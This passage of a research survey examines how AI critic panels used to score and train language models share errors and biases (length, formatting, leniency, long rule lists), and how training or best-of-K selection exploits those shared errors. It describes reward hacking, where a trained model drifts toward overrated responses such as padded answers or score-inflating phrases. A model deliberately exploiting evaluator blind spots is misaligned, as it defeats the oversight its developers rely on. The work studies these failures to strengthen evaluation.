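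Pairwise correlations also underestimated joint failures in real data. Chen gave 67 language models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model of the hidden scores, fitted to the language models' pairwise correlations, had predicted about 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because every language model failed on only 17 problems, but it suggests that some problems are hard for all the models. Such problems limit the accuracy of any rule that chooses among the models' own answers.

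### Shared bias

The errors in the ranking example were correlated, but they varied unpredictably from one response to the next. A shared bias is worse for training because it follows a pattern. Suppose a short answer has a true quality of 7.0, a longer one has 6.5, and every critic adds 0.6 points to the longer answer. The longer answer then scores 7.1 and wins. Adding more critics doesn't change the result, and if they make no other errors, they never disagree.

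If the critics do make other errors, averaging can make the outcome worse. Suppose each critic also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. A single critic then prefers the worse answer 53% of the time, a panel of nine 58%, and a panel of a hundred 76%. Averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes let the better answer win. This is again the reverse case of Condorcet's theorem, because each critic is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

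Random mistakes in rankings mostly slow training down. They favour different kinds of response on different prompts, so their effects largely cancel over many prompts. But a bias towards longer answers pushes the model in the same direction every time. A panel that ranks 15% of pairs wrongly at random could therefore train a better model than one that ranks only 5% wrongly but always errs in favour of the longer answer.

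### Common error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect these ideas to a panel's disagreement, which developers can observe without knowing the right answer. They write critic $j$'s score for response $a$ as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is the critic's leniency or harshness on this prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that changes from response to response. The offset $b_j$ drops out of comparisons between responses, but the bonus for length does not. It belongs to $e_j$, because some responses get it and others don't.

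In the simplest case, the error splits into a common part $c$, which is the same for all critics, and an individual part $u_j$, and these parts are independent of one another. Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance between the critics' scores and the panel's mean. If the critics also have the same offset, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

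The common part of the critics' errors raises the variance of the panel's error but doesn't affect how much the critics disagree. For nine critics with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the common part has variance 0.4 and each individual part has variance 0.6. The panel's error then has variance 0.47 and the average disagreement is 0.53, which add up to 1, the variance of a single critic's error.

Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether the panel is right. If a response has a true quality of 6 and three critics all score it 7, they agree, but their mean is one point too high. If they score it 9, 3 and 6, they disagree strongly, but their mean is exactly right. A developer who discards responses that divide the critics may throw away cases where averaging would have cancelled the errors, while keeping those that every critic misjudged in the same way.

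Disagreement among critics can still help identify ambiguous prompts, or a critic that uses the scale differently from the rest. It also shows how much averaging can help, because averaging reduces only the critics' individual errors.

### Why scores alone can't reveal the common error

One might hope to estimate the common error by collecting more scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't work without outside information. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible responses to a prompt. Now suppose that the true quality was really $q + h$ all along and that every critic's error was really $e_j - h$. The sum is unchanged:

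$$(q+h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j$$

Every critic gives every response the same score as before, so the critics disagree by the same amount. Only the common error has changed, by $-h$, and no one can use the scores to tell the two accounts apart.

For example, let $h$ be 0.3 for long answers and -0.3 for short ones, with equal numbers of each. If a panel scores long answers 0.6 points higher on average, the long answers may be better by 0.6, or the two kinds may be equally good and the critics may share a 0.6-point bias toward long answers. Adding critics with the same preference, or gathering scores on a million more prompts, would not show which explanation is correct.

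There are two ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. One is to assume something about quality, for instance that padding an answer with repetition can't improve it. The other is to use an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as human labels or an answer key. Anchors have errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in an anchor looks exactly like an error the panel shares, and they address this with a second, independent anchor.

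### Picking the best of K responses

A panel that is accurate on average can still overrate the response it picks. Choosing the highest score favours responses that the panel happened to score too high, and the effect grows with the number of responses. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on this effect for best-of-K selection.

Let $z_k$ be the panel's error on response $k$, ignoring the constant offset. The error on the chosen response can't exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, so it is enough to bound that. For any positive number $\lambda$,

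$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is smaller than the sum of all the exponentials. The second assumes that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, gives the bound:

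$$\text{expected overstatement} \;\le\; \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

With nine critics and 16 responses, the bound on overstatement is 1.61 standard deviations of a critic's error at $\rho = 0.4$ and 0.78 if the critics are independent. For a single critic it is 2.35. The bound grows slowly with the number of responses, rising from 1.61 to only 2.27 when 16 responses become 256. By the same argument, the expected loss in true quality from using the chosen response instead of the best one available is at most twice the bound.

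These are upper limits, and typical results are much better. The table shows results for 16 responses, assuming that quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality varies as much as a single critic's errors do.

| Panel | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nine critics, $\rho = 0.4$ | 1.61 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
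| Nine independent critics | 0.78 | 0.19 | 1.68 |

True quality here is the gain over an average response, and a perfect critic would achieve 1.77. The correlated panel still achieves most of that gain, but its shared errors make its own score a poor measure of progress. It overstates the quality of its choice by 0.68 on average, more than three times as much as the independent panel.

Afrin and Shihab ran simulations with the same kind of data, using up to eight critics and 32 responses. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They drew the errors from a normal distribution, so the simulations check the mathematics but not how real critics behave.

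### The assumptions, and how training breaks them

The bound requires the critics' scores to be on a common scale, or a critic that uses a wide range will dominate the mean. The responses must come from a fixed source, such as one model with unchanged weights, and the critics' errors must average zero over that source, apart from the constant offsets. Large errors must also be rare, and the variance and correlation don't determine how often they occur. The critics' errors on different responses needn't be independent of one another.

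Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether selecting high-scoring responses improves quality depends on how rare extreme errors are. They treat the score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and keep only responses that score above a threshold. If the error has a light tail, meaning that large values become rare very quickly, raising the threshold keeps increasing the average quality of the selected responses. If the error's tail is much heavier than that of quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected responses back down to that of all responses.

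Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the whole panel add 20 points, and that such responses are otherwise average. Someone who samples 16 responses will find the phrase less than 2% of the time, but someone who samples 5,000 will almost certainly find it and choose a response that contains it. The panel could therefore look reliable in small tests and still fail when many more responses are sampled.

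Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising drift from the reference model is no guarantee either. When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift by producing rare, extremely overrated responses. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Critics that score from 1 to 10 can't make unlimited errors, which rules out the most extreme cases. Kwa and colleagues caution that their positive results require errors to be independent of quality, which seems not to hold in practice.

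Continued training causes a different problem because it can move the model towards responses that the critics misjudge. This can break a condition that Afrin and Shihab need when they extend their bound to searches in which each new response can depend on earlier scores. The extension requires that, given all earlier results, the panel's errors still average zero and have light tails.

The length bonus shows how this happens. Before training, long answers might be a small share of the model's output, so the average error measured on that output would be small. The average error rises as training makes long answers more common. The correlation between the critics' errors can rise too, because averaging dilutes a mistake that only one critic makes, so training favors responses that benefit from shared mistakes more strongly. A value of $\rho$ measured on the original model's responses may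 therefore underestimate the correlation on the trained model's responses.

Once nearly every answer is long, the bonus is almost the same for the whole group and cancels out of most comparisons. Training then puts less pressure on the model to write long answers, but the model keeps writing them because any shorter answer it tries still starts 0.6 points behind.

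## How often critics err together

To measure how strongly critics' errors correlate, researchers need reference labels to judge the critics against. The correlation of about 0.4 in the previous section's examples comes from Kohli, who used items with labels from 100 people each. So many labels help researchers distinguish critics' mistakes from questions on which people disagree.

### Nine critics and 1,000 items

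The items come from ChaosNLI, a collection of natural language inference problems. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement between people, and counted the most common human label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the reader decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, while in AlphaNLI the reader chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

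The panel had nine critics from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They all received the same prompt. For each of the 36 pairs of critics, Kohli calculated phi, the correlation between their errors when each verdict is either right or wrong. Phi is 1 when two critics fail on exactly the same items.

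On MNLI, Claude was wrong on 317 items and Gemini on 324. Their errors had a phi correlation of 0.60, the highest of any pair in the panel, which corresponds to about 234 shared errors, compared with about 103 if their errors were independent. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest phi, 0.16, which corresponds to about 143 shared errors, compared with 108 expected by chance. The average phi was 0.39, so the nine critics were equivalent to 2.18 independent critics (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Panels of five drawn from the same nine already averaged 1.96.

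To find out what the correlation cost in accuracy, Kohli simulated critics that erred independently. Each simulated critic kept the habits of a real one, such as how often it mistook "neutral" for "contradiction". Kohli estimated these habits separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. For each item, the program drew nine independent votes and took the majority, and it repeated this 10,000 times. The predicted accuracy was about 94%, but the real panel reached only 72.0%. (The prediction is higher than the 87% in the earlier example partly because there are two wrong labels here. Wrong votes can split between them, so four correct votes out of nine can be enough.)

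Kohli repeated the analysis on the other two datasets and on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the critic picks the better of two responses. This task is much closer to how critics supply rewards.

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Predicted if independent | Best single critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
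| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The last column makes panels look worse than they would be in practice, because Kohli identified the best critic after seeing the correct answers. A developer without an answer key might choose a worse one, since the best critic varied by dataset. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine critics averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen critic by 4.5 points on average.

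All nine critics agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. Every critic was therefore wrong on 51 items, while a simulation of independent critics predicted fewer than one such item.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the critics' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the critics to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, raised the average correlation to 0.46 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Step-by-step reasoning may also have led the critics to read the sentences more strictly than the human labellers had, which would count as a shared error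 in this test.

Kohli estimated that ten human labellers would have an effective number of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the critics' figures. The study treated the labellers as exchangeable, drawing ten of the 100 labels at random for each item, so it can't show how far the errors of ten particular people would overlap. The comparison also favours humans. The human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

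### Surveys of many more models

Nine critics are a small sample. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford University's HELM. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

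These percentages are not comparable with phi. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, while phi measures how often the models fail on the same questions. If critics only had to choose between two responses, two critics that were both wrong would match 100% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models had the most closely matching errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 for sharing a developer. Replacing weak critics with stronger ones may therefore make a panel more accurate but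 less independent.

In a third test, which was closer to grading, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how far the models share errors, because when the human rating of a résumé is too low, models that rated it correctly all appear to overrate it.

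Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers designed a measure, called CAPA, that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is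 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree exactly as often as their accuracies imply.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks.

Goel and colleagues also found that critics tended to give higher scores to the models most similar to them. Nine critics marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. After the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the likely reason by using one model's answers as the answer key. This overrated weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as right when the grading model had made the same mistake. In training, a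 critic would similarly reward the trained model for errors the two share.

### When every model fails

All 67 models that Chen tested on a set of mathematics problems failed on 5.2% of them. Chen also found that joint failure depends heavily on how a question is asked. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the answer options and had a panel of five AI critics grade the written answers. All the models failed on 10 of 79 questions, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

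Much of this contrast probably reflects guessing. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that none of them was right would be less than one in a million. Questions that no model can answer can therefore go unnoticed on multiple-choice tests. Some of the ten joint failures may also be grading errors, since the five critics could all have rejected the same correct answer. Chen graded solutions to another 63 programming problems by running the code, which avoids this weakness, and all 18 models failed on 5 of them.

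Chen's results also show that a mixed panel helps when its members are similarly accurate. In a pool of 15 models, majority votes by three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard benchmark, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix, because the weaker members outvoted the stronger one. In a separate test, Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model. The different models had an error correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for the repeated samples. Their vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data.

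### Same family or different families

Repeated votes from the same critic are far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built each jury from repeated samples of a single model. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between responses, errors within a jury had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by about 8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by less than one when they included the correlation.

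Yang and colleagues also combined different models, and these juries too were less accurate than independent votes would have been. Mixing model families therefore didn't remove the correlation between errors. It could have reduced it, since even a small correlation would make a jury less accurate than independent votes.

Researchers disagree about how much mixing families helps. Kohli found that it made little difference on MNLI. The two same-family pairs had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all mixed families: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the best critic from each family reduced the effective number of critics from 2.18 to 1.93.

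*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studied critics from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three tasks at Amazon: judging whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. On toxicity, the connection between critics was stronger within families (0.44 to 0.57) than across them (0.30). The paper's conference poster says that critics from the same provider are not independent, and attributes this to shared training data, training methods and architecture.

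| Study | Task | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Inference (MNLI) | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli | Choosing responses (RewardBench) | Error correlation | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Chen | Mix of easier benchmarks | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Relevance | Coupling | 0.40–0.48 | 0.38 |
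| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Toxicity | Coupling | 0.44–0.57 | 0.30 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Summaries | Coupling | 0.10–0.32 | 0.11 |

The RewardBench figures in the table are calculated from Kohli's overall average of 0.44 and a published gap of 0.109 between same-family and cross-family pairs. Same-family pairs have the higher value everywhere in the table except for DeepSeek's models on summaries, where the value is 0.098 within the family and 0.111 across families. The studies therefore disagree mainly about the size of the family effect, and there are at least three possible reasons for that.

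Phi and couplings measure different things. Phi includes every error that two critics share, whatever the cause. A coupling measures how strongly two critics' votes go together after the statistical model has accounted for the true label and all the other critics' votes. Suppose every critic tends to call sarcastic comments toxic. The other critics' votes already predict this, so it adds little to the coupling between any two of them. A habit that only two DeepSeek models share would strengthen the coupling between those two. Couplings therefore mainly reflect habits specific to a model family, while phi also includes errors common to the whole panel.

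The Amazon model also estimated the couplings without human labels. It inferred the true labels from the critics' votes, so if almost every critic makes the same mistake, the inferred label will tend to match that mistake. The estimates can therefore miss errors common to all families.

The gap probably also depends on the task. It was largest for toxicity, possibly because each company trains its models to follow its own policies on harmful content. For relevance, the gap was small and closer to Kohli's result on MNLI. Family effects are also hard to estimate from few models, and Kohli's panel contained only two same-family pairs. The poster gives no margins of error for its couplings.

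The third reason is that the critics share a prompt. If it is ambiguous, critics from different companies may misread it in the same way, which would raise the correlation across families. Kohli's tests of other prompts don't rule this out, because all nine critics used the same prompt in each test. A better test would give different critics different prompts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by giving seven models from different families three prompts each. The resulting 21 critics checked product information, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

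The 21 critics had an average error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6, yet their majority vote beat every individual critic. The comparison favoured the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues automatically accepted a label as correct when the panel agreed with the program that had created it. Experts reviewed only the other cases and a sample of the accepted ones. In that sample, they overturned none of 100 unanimous verdicts, so unanimity was more reliable here than on MNLI, although the effective number was similar. This may be because product descriptions usually settle the question, and because these 100 verdicts also matched the program's label.

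If the RewardBench correlations are typical, mixing families helps modestly. Three critics from one family would have an effective number of 1.44, compared with 1.61 for three from different families. Three samples from one model, at Chen's correlation of 0.80, would have only 1.15.

Critics can also favour responses from their own model family, which is a separate problem from making the same mistakes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had critics from four families compare responses from models in those families. A family's responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's critic than from the others. This preference should matter less in GRPO than on a leaderboard, because every response in a group comes from the same trained model, but a critic could still favour responses that resemble its own writing.

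### Hard items, ambiguous labels or common training

Critics might fail together because an item is hard, because its label is doubtful, or because they learned the same things in training. The remedy is better critics for hard items, better human data for doubtful labels, and critics with different origins for shared training.

Doubtful labels explain some of the overlap. In Kohli's data, 36 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine critics got wrong were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer, so calling these verdicts errors is a little harsh. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. Kohli's simulated human labellers had nothing in common except the items, and their effective number of 5.79 out of ten corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08, compared with an average of 0.39 for the critics. On the 179 items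 where at least 80% of people agreed, the critics still had an effective number of only 2.67. Their correlation was also higher on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, than on MNLI.

Errors in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause either, at least on one task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. The study also found no clear difference in correlation between models of the same family and other models.

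Item difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for shared errors. Kohli's simulation accounted for difficulty by sorting items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI. Using ten groups explained 13.5%. But some items are easy for people and hard for language models, and this method can't detect them.

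In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) instead estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. Their statistical model assigns an ability to each language model and a difficulty to each answer option, and assumes that errors are otherwise independent. Once they included difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On this account, the models fail together largely because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting.

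The weakness of this approach is that a question can look hard because the models share a blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them almost vanished, because the method treated any question those models all missed as hard. When they added models from other companies, the correlations between OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of difficulty and ability can make any set of answers look independent, so the HELM data fit either explanation. Using a different method, Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why stronger models make more similar mistakes.

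Test formats can create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined why models tend to get some groups of questions right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model. Multiple-choice surveys therefore call for caution, although Kohli's result barely changed when the labels appeared in reverse order.

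The best evidence that common training causes shared errors comes from differences between groups of models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more matching errors, even after accounting for accuracy. In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that matched developers and model families better than strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that some of the correlation in that data comes from common origins. But companies differ in many ways, and none of these studies varied the training data while holding everything else constant. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

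## Which biases critics share and which cancel out

Error correlations show how often critics are wrong together, but not in which direction. Averaging the critics' scores doesn't remove a bias they share, but opposite biases can offset each other, as when one critic overrates long answers and another underrates them.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find a bias, researchers change a feature of the response that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or tone, without changing its quality, and check whether the critic's verdict changes. This separates biases, such as accepting "0.11 is greater than 0.9" only when the response cites an impressive-sounding book, from ordinary mistakes, such as accepting it because the critic can't compare decimals.

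Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used this method to build JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They started with pairs of responses that people had ranked. For seven of the biases, an AI model rewrote both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The researchers then discarded any new pair in which a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer preferred the better response. A critic's score is the share of its correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

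Each of the 18 critics was susceptible to every bias it was tested on. Overall scores ranged from 10.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 42.4% (Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for grading). Attractive formatting overturned between 12.2% and 61.9% of correct verdicts, including 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its worst category.

These scores can't show whether critics' biases oppose each other. The rewriting always gives the feature to the worse response, so a critic that dislikes long answers will keep choosing the better one and look unbiased. The filtering also removes the pairs that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark probably understates biases that other critics share with it. It kept only 304 of the 500 formatting pairs, compared with 397 of the 500 that tested emotional tone.

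Zhou and colleagues also trained a critic to resist these biases. After training, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 10.8% of its correct verdicts, down from 26.9%. Similar training without the biased examples reduced the share to 20.7%. However, the trained critic was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%), so it may have learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad response. A critic like this could offset the bias of others in a panel, but it would also mark down good responses that are well formatted.

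In one of the 12 tests, the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse response, and critics reversed between 8.8% and 43.6% of their correct verdicts. Critics that see one another's votes while discussing their verdicts may therefore copy a mistake they would not have made alone.

### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared the direction of five critics' preferences using pairs of responses that deserved a tie. In one set, both responses had the same content, but one used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In another set of 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer response minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the critic always chose the formatted or longer one.

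| Critic | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | -0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | -0.04 |
| Average of the five | +0.53 | +0.18 |

All five critics preferred formatted text, so averaging their scores leaves a large formatting bias. For length, some critics had negative biases, which offset part of the others' positive ones. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one critic from each company, would have an average length bias of 0.08 but an average formatting bias of 0.51.

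Majority voting would make the formatting bias worse. If these three critics never declared a tie and decided independently, they would choose the formatted version 88%, 84% and 55% of the time, an average of 76%. Their majority would choose it 87% of the time. For length, they would choose the longer version 54% of the time on average, and their majority would choose it 56% of the time.

The cancellation is also less certain than the opposite signs suggest. Claude's score of -0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs. Chance could easily produce that gap, unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties. Even if Claude does prefer shorter answers, that preference is much weaker than Llama's preference for longer ones, so it would take nearly four votes from Claude to offset one from Llama. Two critics can also have opposite average biases without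 disagreeing on the same responses, and the panel would then still reward padding on some prompts.

A preference for formatting can be reasonable, since headings can make an answer easier to read. To check whether the critics overvalue formatting, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the critics chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With only two people, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that most of these critics overvalue formatting.

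Asking the critics to reason step by step reduced Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No strategy Soumik tested reliably reduced length bias across all the models. The critics did favour longer answers when the length was useful. When Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time.

### Leniency towards mistakes

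Uniform leniency does no harm in GRPO, but leniency towards mistakes does, because it raises the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of leniency using feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most critics approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. This leniency had little effect on their overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a critic that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

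The critics also missed many of the same mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 critics, compared with the roughly 2% expected if each critic had independently missed 75% of them. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four critics veto a comment raised this to 30.9%, while still approving 95.5% of the valid comments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments but approving only 83.8% of the valid ones. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection 0, this critic would give valid comments an average reward 0.37 higher than invalid ones. The gap would be only 0.21 for a critic that approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. The stricter critic therefore gives a stronger training signal, even though it wrongly rejects more valid comments.

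Jain and colleagues propose correcting for leniency with a small set of human labels. If a share $g$ of a model's outputs is valid, and a critic approves a share $v^+$ of valid outputs and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones, its overall approval rate should be

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

Suppose a critic with $v^+ = 0.96$ and $v^- = 0.25$ approves 93% of a model's outputs. Solving for $g$ gives (0.93 - 0.75)/0.21, so about 86% of the outputs are valid. Small changes in the approval rate shift this estimate considerably. For example, an approval rate of 94% would raise it to 90%. The researchers therefore fitted the equation to all 14 critics and all 14 feedback-writing models at once, using the human labels to keep the estimates accurate.

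With labels for five models, the correction's estimate for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The best veto rule was off by 2.8 points, but that is its largest error across six models, not its average, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Without any labels, the correction's error was 15.8 points, which is consistent with the proof that critics' scores alone can't reveal an error they share. The correction estimates only how many of a model's outputs are valid, not which ones, so it can't directly supply a reward for each response.

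### Long lists of rules

Critics can become more lenient when they have more rules to check. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (November 2026) tested six critics on 500 conversations with AI models. The critics judged whether the AI had broken any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They checked each rule separately and then all 57 together.

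In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply for breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when that was the only rule in the prompt, but found no violation when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

Each critic's rate of finding violations showed a statistically significant change on between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as a rule to be concise. But all six critics also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

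Liao and colleagues also counted how often a critic's verdict on the whole list of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57. Part of that increase arises because each extra rule adds another chance for a false alarm. If a critic wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time on each rule, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. The changes on individual rules are therefore better evidence of leniency.

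The separate verdicts aren't always right either. In another example, an AI told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards a violation when it had only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour. When given the full list of rules, it described the advice as encouraging safe behaviour. The study shows that the length of the list changes the verdict, but it has no answer key to show which is correct.

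A panel can't average this effect away if every critic receives the same long rubric. Dividing the rules among the critics would shorten each critic's list. Requiring critics to judge every rule before giving an overall verdict made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Liao and colleagues also reduced the inconsistency by training a critic and by rewriting the rules.

### Stronger critics and the order of responses

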